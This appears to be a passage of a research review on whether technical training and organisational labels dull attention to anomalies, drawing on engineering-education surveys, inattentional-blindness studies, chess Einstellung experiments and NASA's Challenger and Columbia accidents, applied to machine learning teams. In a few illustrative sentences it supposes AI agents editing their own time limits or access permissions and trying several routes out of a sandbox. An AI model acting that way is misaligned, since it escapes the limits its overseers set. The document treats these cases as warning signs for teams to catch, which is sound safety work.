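| | Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| | Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Important to you personally? | Improving society | 3.32 | 3.24 | −0.08 |
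| | Being active in the community | 2.87 | 2.68 | −0.19 |
| | Promoting racial understanding | 2.59 | 2.20 | −0.39 |
| | Helping others in need | 3.11 | 2.89 | −0.22 |

Every average fell, and Cech's better-known article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), found the same with 326 students at the four colleges, more than half of them at MIT. In an interview with a society of professional engineers, NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014), she said that the students answered on entry and again in their third or fourth year, and that those who took engineering jobs answered a third time, 18 months after graduation. The three career questions and a combined score for personal concern all declined significantly, and *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* reports that interest did not return among the graduates working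 as engineers.

The biggest drops in the table are in the answers about careers. A student who rates "understanding how people use machines" lower after three years may care less about users, or may have come to believe, perhaps correctly, that employers promote engineers for other things. The combined score for personal concern fell at most about half as far as the career score. The ratio depends on whether the personal concern scale ran to 4 or 5, and the 2010 paper gives both. Either change could affect conduct, since an engineer who expects no credit for thinking about users has less reason to do it.

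Because Cech compared students with their own earlier answers, the decline can't come from worried students dropping out. It could come from growing older, though. The study had no comparison group, such as history students, who may also lose some idealism between 18 and 22.

Cech dealt with this by asking students how much their programmes emphasised ethics, policy and a broad education. In the 2010 data, students who saw more emphasis in their first year lost less concern later, and she concluded that the lack of emphasis caused the decline. That conclusion is too strong, because her statistical models, which also included gender and college, explained only about 4 percent of the variation in how career beliefs changed and 6 percent of that in personal concern. The emphasis score also measures only what students perceived, and those who care about ethics may notice more of it in lectures.

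In the 2014 data, Cech could clearly link only one of four perceived emphases, the one on ethical and social issues, to all four later measures. The links with policy, general education and writing were less consistent. Students' beliefs hardly differed between the four colleges, even though the colleges emphasised different things. This was surprising because Smith and Olin had new programmes designed to stress ethics. If emphasis strongly affected students, their beliefs should have differed between colleges as well as between individuals. Because they hardly did, it is more likely that part of the link reflects differences among the students who responded.

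Cech thinks the cause is three beliefs that engineers pass on to students. The first is that politics and culture have no place in technical work. The second is that technical and social skills are separate, and that technical skills are worth more. The third is that people succeed or fail on merit, which makes questions about disadvantage seem irrelevant.

None of her questions tests whether students notice a technical anomaly. Graduates might care less about society than they did at 18 and yet be far better at finding a leaked variable. In the NSPE interview, Cech connects social concern with noticing technical faults through a story she heard from a graduate student in computer science. His laboratory was building face-recognition software to help autistic children learn what facial expressions mean. When visiting high school students couldn't get it to work, one of them said that it didn't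 work on Black people, and he was right. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and no one had thought to try it on anyone else. The visitors found a technical fault in one visit, but the story is second-hand, and training may not be why the laboratory missed the fault. An all-white group of untrained people might have missed it too.

### What computing courses leave out

Abstraction, in computer science, means setting aside details that don't matter to a task. A program that sorts names, for example, works the same way whoever the names belong to. Malazita and Resetar (2019), in *Infrastructures of abstraction*, argue that courses teach this habit so thoroughly that students learn to treat social and political questions as details to set aside. They describe "Critical CS1", an introductory course designed to counteract this by teaching computer science through feminist and critical race theory.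 They say the structure of the curriculum, the IT systems, the classroom culture and the practice of coding all hindered the attempt. Malazita and Resetar advocate the course's approach and describe only one course, so their account can't show how much a typical course changes students.

*Do Abstractions Have Politics?* (2021) makes a similar complaint about courses on algorithms. Students learn to implement a given specification and to compare designs by the code's behaviour and efficiency, but not to ask whether the specification was a good one.

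The complaint is about politics, but the habit could also make people miss ordinary faults. In the invented hospital case, the leak becomes obvious once someone asks who fills in the new field and when. A student who has learned to treat a table as columns of numbers has set that information aside. Nobody in these classrooms tested whether students stop asking such questions.

A first-person essay in the magazine Commune shows how a class can discourage such questions without forbidding them. Students were debating how much detail to show in data on campaign contributions. The author asked whether this was a technical problem or a political one about how elections should work. Nobody answered, and the instructor took the silence as a signal to move on. An instructor with a schedule to keep might move on from any digression, but a student who often sees this happen will learn what counts as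 on topic.

Eight computer science undergraduates at McGill University in Montreal disagreed in interviews about how important ethics was, but they agreed that their courses, their activities outside class and their future employers would not value or reward it. If that is typical, part of the apparent loss of concern for ethics comes from students correctly recognising that it won't be rewarded, and they might show more concern if it were.

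In a master's thesis at the same university, Halmaghi (2019) makes the stronger claim that once students learn to recast a situation as a problem that a computer can solve, they find it very hard to think about the situation in its full complexity. The ethnographer Samantha Breslin calls this skill "rendering technical". Some of the eight undergraduates still thought ethics important, which is a small counterexample to Halmaghi's claim.

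Interviewers spoke to 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university, a group closer to the people who go on to build AI systems. Most were deeply concerned about the ethical and public welfare issues that AI raises, even though they had completed a first degree and were well into technical training. The majority felt unprepared to handle such issues at work. They said their courses often left AI ethics out or treated it as a "soft skill".

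### Two witnesses from an earlier AI

Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, claimed that his training had changed what he was able to think. Agre (1997) describes spending much of his first years as a graduate student looking for an original thesis topic. Every topic seemed to lead to a few technical solutions that someone had already worked out. When he studied how a machine might learn concepts, for example, he kept arriving at the same mathematical structure. He saw only years later that this structure was inescapable only for someone who started from the field's assumptions.

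He couldn't get help from other subjects either. He had absorbed the field's preference for formal mechanisms so completely that he could read philosophy or social science only at the level of a popular book. He understood the words, but he tried to read every text as a description of how a mechanism works.

One of his examples is the word "planning". In AI programs of the time, a plan was a data structure that worked much like a computer program, but researchers also used "planning" for anything orderly in human behaviour. When a critic said that people don't run their lives by executing plans, AI researchers heard the absurd claim that human behaviour has no order at all. Because they used the word so broadly, they found the objection almost impossible to understand. Something similar could happen with "overfitting" if practitioners used it for every failure on new data, because a failure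 with a different cause would then seem to need no explanation.

Agre began to free himself from these ideas by writing detailed notes on his own daily life. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, invented names for recurring features of everyday activity, such as the "hassle", a small problem that recurs in a routine. His example was cutlery slipping towards the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. After writing up one hassle in full, he started noticing others without trying, especially similar ones. He found that writing out a whole episode also raised many questions unrelated to what he had been looking for, and this was his answer to the objection that people who look for hassles will find only hassles.

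Agre blamed one vocabulary for narrowing his attention and credited another with widening it. The difference, by his account, was that he used the new words to collect detailed observations, while he could fit any observation to "planning" without revising the concept. Similarly, a label would make a machine learning team more observant if they had to write down what happened each time they used it, and less observant if they stopped discussing a behaviour once they had labelled it.

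This is one man's account, written from memory many years later, after he had left the field. He also attributes half of the problem to his earlier education rather than to AI. He had gone to college early as a mathematics prodigy, took few humanities courses there, and arrived at MIT knowing little besides mathematics and computers. *Critical Technical Awakenings* (Malik and Malik, 2021) discusses several other computer scientists who wrote of "waking up" from a narrow technical outlook. But people who never felt narrowed don't write about waking up, so such accounts cannot show how common the experience is.

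A wider view does not necessarily produce better machines, either. Agre's alternative drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masís (2014) judges that this alternative contributed less by offering a workable kind of AI than by pressing technical people to examine their own assumptions.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among people of the same generation who built expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by following rules. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she reported that they regarded building the system as their real work and tended not to count the meetings, conversations and administration that took up much of their time. She saw this tendency in their programs too, which left out much of the social side of the expertise they were meant to capture.

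Both accounts concern programs whose rules people wrote by hand, and today's practitioners expect surprises more than Agre's colleagues did, so the particular blind spots probably haven't survived. Forsythe's observation about real work may have lasted better, since reading a colleague's odd log or telling another team about it also doesn't bring an engineer closer to a finished system.

### Training that sharpens attention

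The best evidence that teaching can help people notice problems comes from a survey of working engineers. *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024) asked a representative sample of engineers in the United States where, if anywhere, they had been trained in their responsibilities to the public. Those trained in engineering classes were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on a concern. Training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college made comparatively little difference. In Michigan Engineering's *Educating people-first engineers* (2024), Cech said that only about a third of employed engineers had received such training in their undergraduate engineering programmes.

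In *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech report on a survey of over 500 engineers, apparently the same one. Those with formal training were 30 percent more likely to have noticed an ethical issue and 52 percent more likely to have taken action. If both figures compare shares of all the engineers in each group, and everyone who acted had first noticed an issue, then among engineers who noticed one, those with training were only about 17 percent more likely to act (1.52 / 1.30 ≈ 1.17). Most of the difference would then be in noticing, the step that training is supposed to dull.

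The survey has two weaknesses. Engineers reported their own training from memory, and those who care about ethics may have chosen such classes or remember them better. The survey also doesn't measure false alarms, because nobody knows how many real issues either group faced, so the trained engineers may just have needed less evidence to call something an issue. An ethics class could work like the warning in the 2022 dog-breed experiment, which made one group stricter about both sound and faulty models.

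Finelli, Goldenkoff and Davis (2022), in *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, gave 120 employed engineers one of four ethical dilemmas, chosen at random. Engineers who reported relevant training as undergraduates were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work or to say that such things happen all the time. One would expect the second remark from a group that has come to accept warning signs as normal. However, the researchers did not randomly assign the training, so these differences may have other causes.

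In *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, Cech told IEEE Spectrum that the single ethics class, cut off from the "real" technical content, "may be part of the problem". A decade later, she and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli piloted a one-credit course of their own. *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs* (Cech and Finelli, 2025) describes the course, which ran for two hours a week over seven weeks at the University of Michigan. Students read about whistleblowing, discussed what stops engineers from speaking up, and wrote newspaper-style opinion pieces about a technology that worried them.

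Sixteen students took the course, and Cech and Finelli surveyed them on the first and last days. By the end, the students agreed significantly more strongly that they worried about how advances in technology affect Americans' privacy and security. Most of the other reported changes went in the hoped-for direction, but the group was too small to confirm them. With 16 people, answers have to shift by about three quarters of a standard deviation (measured on the individual changes) for an 80 percent chance of a significant result. Several students wrote that they had learned about problems they had never considered.

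Cech and Finelli suspect that their students already cared more than most, since the course was optional, and that it might have a larger effect on students required to take it. It might also have a smaller effect, because volunteers are more willing to be persuaded. Goldenkoff and Cech report that about a third of the students they interviewed seemed apathetic about ethics training, and one said that paying to attend an ethics class would make them "furious". Because the survey was taken on the last day, it can't show whether any effect lasted until the students' first jobs.

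Other teachers have put the social questions into the technical assignments. In *Socially Responsible Computing in an Introductory Course* (2024), students found such assignments more motivating and felt more able to bring about social change. These findings come from the students' own reflections and don't show whether they became better at noticing risks. Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) argue in *You Can't Sit With Us* that teaching ethics inside computer science tends to reduce ethics to whatever suits a computational approach. A student might then learn to calculate a fairness score and miss a harm that the score doesn't cover.

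The evidence is weaker still for machine learning researchers who take AI safety courses. Field's survey can't separate what the safety fellows learned from any worry they already had, and it did not test whether a safety course helps people recognise unfamiliar faults in a model.

### Following people into machine learning

None of these studies follows machine learning students or staff from their first course into the job. One of the closest, *Responsible Computing* (McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues, 2022), followed first-year computer science students whose peers led their ethics teaching. Another, still planned, would survey engineering students at several California State University campuses as they progress, and could show whether the decline Cech found appears among students from less wealthy families.

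SWE Magazine reports that Claussen, a researcher working with Purdue University, has followed early-career engineers since 2015. Many of them don't know whether a problem is serious enough to count as an ethical concern, or how to report it. Their difficulty is in labelling and responding to problems rather than noticing them. A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, like the one OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach, would address this directly.

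Cech's panel study supports the conclusion that stated concern for the public can fall in the same people during technical education and stay low in their first jobs. That conclusion carries over fairly well to machine learning practitioners, but the size of the fall does not, because her students entered college in 2003 and many practitioners learn the work later and elsewhere. Practitioners told interviewers that they had learned to handle failures, and in some cases to distrust their models, largely through work. A study that stopped at graduation would therefore miss the years in which they form habits of noticing problems.

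To measure dulling directly, researchers would have to test how well the same people notice faults every year or two, including those who had left the field. Each test would need new faults, because those from earlier tests would be familiar. But if the second set were harder, everyone would seem to have become less observant. The usual solution is to prepare two sets and give half the participants one set first and half the other, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

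## Expertise and the unexpected in other professions

Nobody has run repeated tests of this kind on machine learning practitioners, so the worry that training dulls attention to new risks rests largely on research into other professions. Psychologists have shown unexpected objects to radiologists and police officers, and given chess masters problems designed to mislead them. Sociologists and accident investigators have reconstructed how NASA came to accept the faults that destroyed two space shuttles. Only some of this research compares trained people with untrained ones.

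### The gorilla in the lung scans

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while concentrating on something else.

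Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. Retellings tend to omit this group. The passage on inattentional blindness in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review for radiologists, reports the 20 misses and the eye tracking but no comparison with untrained viewers. Without that comparison, a failure common to nearly everyone looks like an effect of training, and people often cite the result as proof that expertise blinds.

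If training made no difference, there would be about a 5 percent chance that all four people who saw the gorilla were radiologists, so the result is weak evidence that radiologists are more likely to notice it. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that too few people noticed the gorilla for the study to settle whether expertise matters.

A gorilla is also a poor stand-in for a medical problem. Hults and colleagues describe another study in which 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans that also showed a large breast mass. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and years of experience did not predict who reported it.

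Results from other professions are mixed. The table shows how many people missed an unexpected object or event. The first four rows come from *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022), and the last two from *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023).

| Task | What was unexpected | More experienced people who missed it | Less experienced people who missed it |
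|---|---|---|---|
| Searching lung scans | A gorilla | 20 of 24 (83%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Stopping a car | A gun on the dashboard | 25 of 75 (33%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| Treating a simulated patient | Signs that explained the illness | 11 of 21 (52%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |
| Watching simulated surgery | Head movements and a leaking tube | 21 of 31 (68%) | 18 of 46 (39%) |
| Comparing fingerprints | A small gorilla at the edge | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
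| Comparing fingerprints | A large gorilla across the print | 18 of 20 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Ekelund and colleagues combined 14 samples totalling 1,153 participants. On average, 56 percent of experts and 62 percent of novices missed the unexpected item. The odds of noticing it were 1.33 times as high for experts as for novices, but the uncertainty range was 0.78 to 2.28, so experts could be either more or less likely to notice it. Experts did not clearly do better when the item was relevant to their work.

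The large gorilla in the fingerprint study is the best evidence here that training can make people miss something. Robson and Tangen drew it as a patch of thickened ridges. Analysts learn to ignore thick ridges because a finger leaves different marks when it presses harder. This habit probably helps with their real work, since they judged 93 percent of the pairs correctly, against 69 percent for the novices, and never declared a false match. The result depends on counting people who mentioned the gorilla only when asked afterwards. The analysts were also about twice as old as the novices on average.

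Something similar could easily happen in machine learning. Engineers learn to ignore small fluctuations in a training curve because most of them mean nothing, so the most experienced engineers could miss a new fault that looks like one. They would be more likely to notice a fault that didn't resemble anything they had learned to ignore.

People who report noticing nothing may still have seen something. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested about 25,000 people online. In one experiment, a red line appeared briefly while participants judged the arms of a cross, and 29 percent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 64 percent of these people answered correctly, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also asked some people whether they had noticed anything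 unusual when no extra line had appeared, and found that participants as a group were reluctant to say yes. Some of what looks like blindness is therefore reluctance to report. A team that asks its testers only whether they noticed anything unusual may miss what a more specific question would reveal.

### Students with a question to answer

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether a narrow question has the same effect on people analysing data. They gave students invented figures for the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken in a day. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. Some students had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The others only had to say what they concluded.

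Nine of the 14 students without a hypothesis found the gorilla (64 percent), compared with five of the 19 who had hypotheses (26 percent). Students with hypotheses often didn't plot the data, because they could answer the set questions without a plot. Yanai and Lercher wrote that students without hypotheses were "almost five times more likely" to find the gorilla, but their figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio. The probability of finding it was about 2.4 times as high for students without hypotheses.

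Even that figure is uncertain, because it comes from only 33 students. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* reanalysed the counts and found that they were about six times as likely if having a hypothesis hinders discovery as if it has no effect. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still see a 14 percent chance of no effect.

The meaning of the experiment is also disputed. Yanai and Lercher report in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that critics called it misdirection because the questions steered students away from an obvious picture. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object more generally in *Data bias* that data have no meaning until someone brings a question to them. The objection has some force, since a person with no expectations could not recognise a surprise. But the students without hypotheses also had expectations, because they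 knew roughly what a plot of two measurements should look like.

In a follow-up by Yanai and Lercher (2021), 171 computer science students said whether they expected richer people to be happier, then looked at a plot that supposedly showed wealth and happiness. Of those who expected a positive correlation, 35 percent concluded that there was one, compared with 13 percent of those who expected a negative correlation.

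Neither experiment varied how much training people had, so neither shows that training dulls attention. Both concern the effect of the task a person is given, which applies directly to machine learning. An engineer asked to report whether accuracy rose can do so without reading any outputs, just as the students could test their hypotheses without plotting the data. A manager can fix this by asking someone to spend an afternoon reading outputs with no set question.

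### A good solution that hides a better one

Experience can also supply an answer so quickly that a person stops looking for a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung (mental set) effect. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet measured it by giving chess players a position that White could win in two ways. One was the "smothered mate", which takes five moves and which every serious player knows. The other was a less familiar mate in three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win.

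All of the players saw the smothered mate first, then looked for a shorter one. Every grandmaster found the three-move mate, as did half of the international masters and 18 percent of the masters. None of the candidate masters found it. They were the weakest group, though still far stronger than the average club player. The researchers then moved one bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate, and everyone who had failed now found the three-move mate, so they had already had the skill to find it.

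To gauge the size of the effect, the researchers gave weaker players the version without the smothered mate. Among players one standard deviation above average, 13 percent solved it. Masters, who are about four standard deviations above average, had a similar success rate when that familiar solution was available. The familiar idea had temporarily reduced the masters' performance by about three standard deviations of skill.

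Twelve other strong players who were shown both solutions predicted that 74 percent of masters and 59 percent of candidate masters would find the shorter mate. They were badly wrong, which suggests that experts can't easily judge when their colleagues are likely to get stuck.

The effect weakened with skill in two further experiments with different problems. In one, a small detail made a standard plan fail, and then other changes made it work again. Four of five grandmasters saw this, but none of the seven weaker specialists did. These results contradict the idea that more expertise always means more rigidity. A beginner who had never heard of the smothered mate would not have been distracted by it, but average players could not find the three-move mate even without that distraction.

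Recording eye movements helped to explain the failures. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that the first idea kept drawing players' attention to information that fitted it, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives. The effect is strongest when the familiar answer is good enough. In *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, all the experts who met a familiar move that was a blunder avoided it.

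Machine learning problems often have answers that are good enough. An engineer who sees an implausible score may suspect leakage, remove a suspicious field and watch the score fall to a normal level. That field may have been the whole problem or only part of it, but the normal score gives the engineer no reason to keep looking. Chess players know that a shorter mate may exist, while an engineer usually has no hint that a better explanation does, so the effect could be stronger in engineering work than in the experiment.

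In *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility* (2010), the management scholar Erik Dane proposed that as people gain expertise, their mental models of the field become more stable, which he called cognitive entrenchment. He expected entrenched experts to find it harder to adapt when a problem changes and harder to produce new ideas. But he expected less entrenchment among experts who work in changing conditions or spend time on tasks outside their field.

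His article develops a theory from other people's findings, without new data. Applied to machine learning, the theory predicts that rapid change should keep practitioners flexible. But the change has to affect the relevant belief. An engineer may learn a new model every few months and still assume that every odd result is a data problem.

### Scientists with their own data

Unlike players solving chess problems with known answers, scientists have to decide whether an odd result is worth investigating. Kevin Dunbar spent months in molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s, recording their regular meetings. He found that the scientists gave anomalies considerable attention and dropped hypotheses that did not fit the evidence. In later work with Jonathan Fugelsang, he reported that more than half of the results were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed the method first, and took an unexpected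 result more seriously when it kept recurring.

In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton wanted to know whether people do the same outside a meeting. They filmed two astronomers studying a galaxy together and a physicist checking the results of his own computer model. All three had held doctorates for more than six years. The researchers noted every feature the scientists mentioned, classified it as expected or anomalous, and counted how often the scientists came back to it.

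While looking at the same image, the astronomers returned to each anomaly an average of 7.4 times and to each expected feature 1.7 times. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2. The astronomers agreed to "gloss over" a cloud of gas in which no stars seemed to be forming, but then kept returning to it for about 20 minutes and proposed four more explanations. The physicist, who believed his model was correct, said he was finished but then went back to puzzling over an odd growth pattern he had already explained.

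This is very different from the stereotype of the scientist who ignores awkward facts. However, Trickett and colleagues observed only three scientists, for a total of little over an hour, and being filmed may have made them more thorough. The researchers could count only the anomalies that the scientists mentioned, so the recordings show what experts do with a surprise they have noticed, but not how many they missed.

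The finding probably applies to researchers who examine their own models because, like the astronomers, they have a stake in the answer. It is less likely to apply to an engineer working through a shared queue of other people's bugs. The astronomers had no queue and could spend 20 minutes on one cloud.

### How NASA accepted O-ring damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, which two rubber seals called O-rings should have kept closed. Many people concluded that managers had broken the rules to keep to a schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued from documents and interviews that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had mostly followed the rules. They had come to accept the damage over several years:

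1. In 1977, tests showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, when its designers had expected it to close. Engineers disagreed about how much this mattered, made some changes and accepted the risk.
2. In November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring in flight for the first time. Engineers looked for the cause, found in tests that even badly cut rings still sealed, and worked out a safety margin.
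3. In 1984, erosion appeared on several more flights. It stayed within the margin, so the group called it acceptable.
4. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past a primary ring. They reasoned that the second ring would hold if the first failed.
5. On a flight that April, a primary ring burned through and gas eroded the backup. NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for one flight after another.

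Vaughan found that each time, engineers saw a sign of danger, formally recorded it as a greater risk, analysed it and formally accepted it, and the shuttle flew. Each acceptance became the starting point for judging the next sign. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Nobody had to be careless at any step, and the engineers' skill at analysis helped make each acceptance convincing.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting, because the forecast temperature was much lower than at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Gas had leaked on a flight launched at 53°F (12°C), but also on one launched at 75°F (24°C), so cold did not seem to be the deciding factor. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

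The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included the undamaged flights in its analysis. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights included all four of the coldest. The engineers had the right suspicion, but that evening's discussion concentrated on the flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

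Safe landings were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if seven damaged flights return safely, the chance of disaster on each could be as high as 35 percent by the usual 95 percent standard (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Engineers also had physical tests to rely on, but the flight record alone should not have reassured anyone.

Vaughan's account is the most detailed study of how a technical group comes to treat a warning sign as acceptable, but it covers only one case, chosen because it ended in disaster. It could apply to a machine learning team that releases successive versions with a known failure and raises the failure rate it accepts each time.

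### "In-family" foam

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003 shows how a category can dull attention to a risk. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle's left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing seven people. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit it, but foam had come off on most flights, and the shuttles had always returned.

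According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), NASA used the term "in-family" for a problem that it had experienced, analysed and understood. An "out-of-family" problem was new or outside the expected range. NASA came to classify foam strikes as in-family. Technicians repaired the damaged tiles after each flight, so the programme began to treat the strikes as a maintenance job instead of a threat to the crew.

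Foam clearly met only the first of the definition's three parts. NASA had experienced many strikes and analysed some, but it did not understand why foam came off or what a large piece would do to the front edge of a wing. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank dented a booster rocket. Managers asked for a study but did not class the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a resolution before the next launch.

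Engineers noticed the foam strike on Columbia within a day, when they examined film of the launch. The piece of foam was unusually large, and they asked for photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers did not pursue the requests because they believed foam could not endanger the flight. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove it safe. The same reversal had occurred on the evening before Challenger's launch. In a test after the Columbia accident, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

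Classifying a problem as "in-family" determined who would deal with it, when, and how urgently, as calling something a "bug" does in machine learning. A tag such as "known issue" could easily have the same effect. If a team has tagged twenty reports of agents editing their own time limits, the twenty-first report will probably get the tag too, even if it is about an agent editing its access permissions.

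A team could guard against this by writing down the limits of each tag, including the largest effect anyone has studied and whether anyone knows the cause. NASA's definition already required that an event be understood. A machine learning team should check this requirement separately, because people can easily mistake a long history of similar events for an explanation.

### Near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge this kind of good luck in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a manager of an unmanned spacecraft who, short of time, had skipped investigating a possible design flaw. In one version the mission succeeded without trouble, and in another the flaw led to the loss of the craft. In the near-miss version the flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because of where the sun happened to be.

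The manager made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the manager of the trouble-free mission, and well above the one whose craft was lost. The participants included NASA staff and space contractors as well as business students, so knowing the industry did not prevent the error.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might disable it. Those told that earlier drives had come through similar storms were more willing to take the risk, although everyone received the same estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people count a near miss as a success and so feel safer after it.

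Students with no experience of spacecraft also showed near-miss bias, so it differs from a dulling caused by professional training. It could still grow over a career, because experienced people have survived more near misses. The experiments can't test this because they used short written cases and did not follow anyone over time.

The wording of a report may counteract the bias. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when a near miss drew attention to how nearly harm had occurred. In machine learning, "the sandbox blocked the agent's request" sounds like a success, but the same event could be reported as "the agent tried four routes out and the last one failed because a server was down", which sounds like a near miss.

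### What one person sees and what a group calls it

The experiments and the accidents concern different failures. A radiologist who misses a breast mass has not noticed it, or at least has not registered it as worth reporting. NASA's engineers noticed the eroded rings and the falling foam, measured them and wrote reports about them. The warnings lost their effect when the organisation classified them as requiring no new action.

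Training often improves perception of things that are part of the job. Radiologists find more nodules than untrained people do, and fingerprint analysts make fewer false matches. For things outside the job, training has an average effect close to zero, though it may help or hurt in a particular case. There is little here to support a general claim that experts see less than beginners.

A group's categories can fail even when its members are observant. Anyone at NASA who wanted to object to a foam strike had to dispute a classification that colleagues had already approved, and noticing more would not have helped. Hiring outsiders might not help much either, because newcomers learn the categories in their first weeks, often as part of learning the job.

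Failures of perception and failures of classification can overlap. The fingerprint analysts had learned from their profession which features to disregard, and this affected what they reported seeing. People can eventually apply a group's category out of habit. The two failures still need different tests. Planted faults can test perception, but to study classification, a researcher has to follow a reported fault through the organisation and record who renamed it, on what evidence, and what stopped happening as a result.

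### How machine learning differs

Four differences limit how much of this research applies to machine learning teams.

| | The better-studied fields | Machine learning | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | The shuttle flew 24 times in five years with much the same joint | Teams may replace a model within months | Less time to grow used to one system's faults, but old labels pass to new systems |
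| Theory | Anatomy, the rules of chess and the physics of hot gas say what to expect | Few theories predict what a particular model will do | Fewer beliefs to defend, but also fewer clear surprises |
| Cost of repeating a test | A new launch or more telescope time is expensive | Many tests take minutes, though the largest training runs do not | Artifacts are easier to rule out, but so are rare faults |
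| Settled standards | NASA had formal definitions, reviews and waivers | Many teams set their own rules or have none | Less official reassurance, but also less record of what a team accepted |

Weak theory most affects people's ability to notice anomalies. The astronomers noticed that stars were missing because they knew where stars should form. By Kuhn's reasoning, a team with no idea what a new model will do can hardly be surprised by it. Such a team has less reason than a chess master to fixate on one answer, but it may accept almost anything as normal.

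Machine learning engineers have an advantage over NASA, which could not launch a shuttle a hundred times to see how often a seal leaked. They can often rerun a strange case the same afternoon. But if a fault occurs in one run out of 50, five clean reruns are weak evidence that it was a fluke, because all five would be clean about 90 percent of the time anyway. An engineer who closes the case on that evidence has treated a near miss as a success.

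The lack of standards makes gradual acceptance harder to detect. Vaughan could trace each step at NASA because people had signed documents recording what they accepted and why. In a machine learning team, the equivalent decision may be a short chat message or a changed threshold in a configuration file. A researcher who wanted to repeat her study would first have to persuade a company to keep those records.
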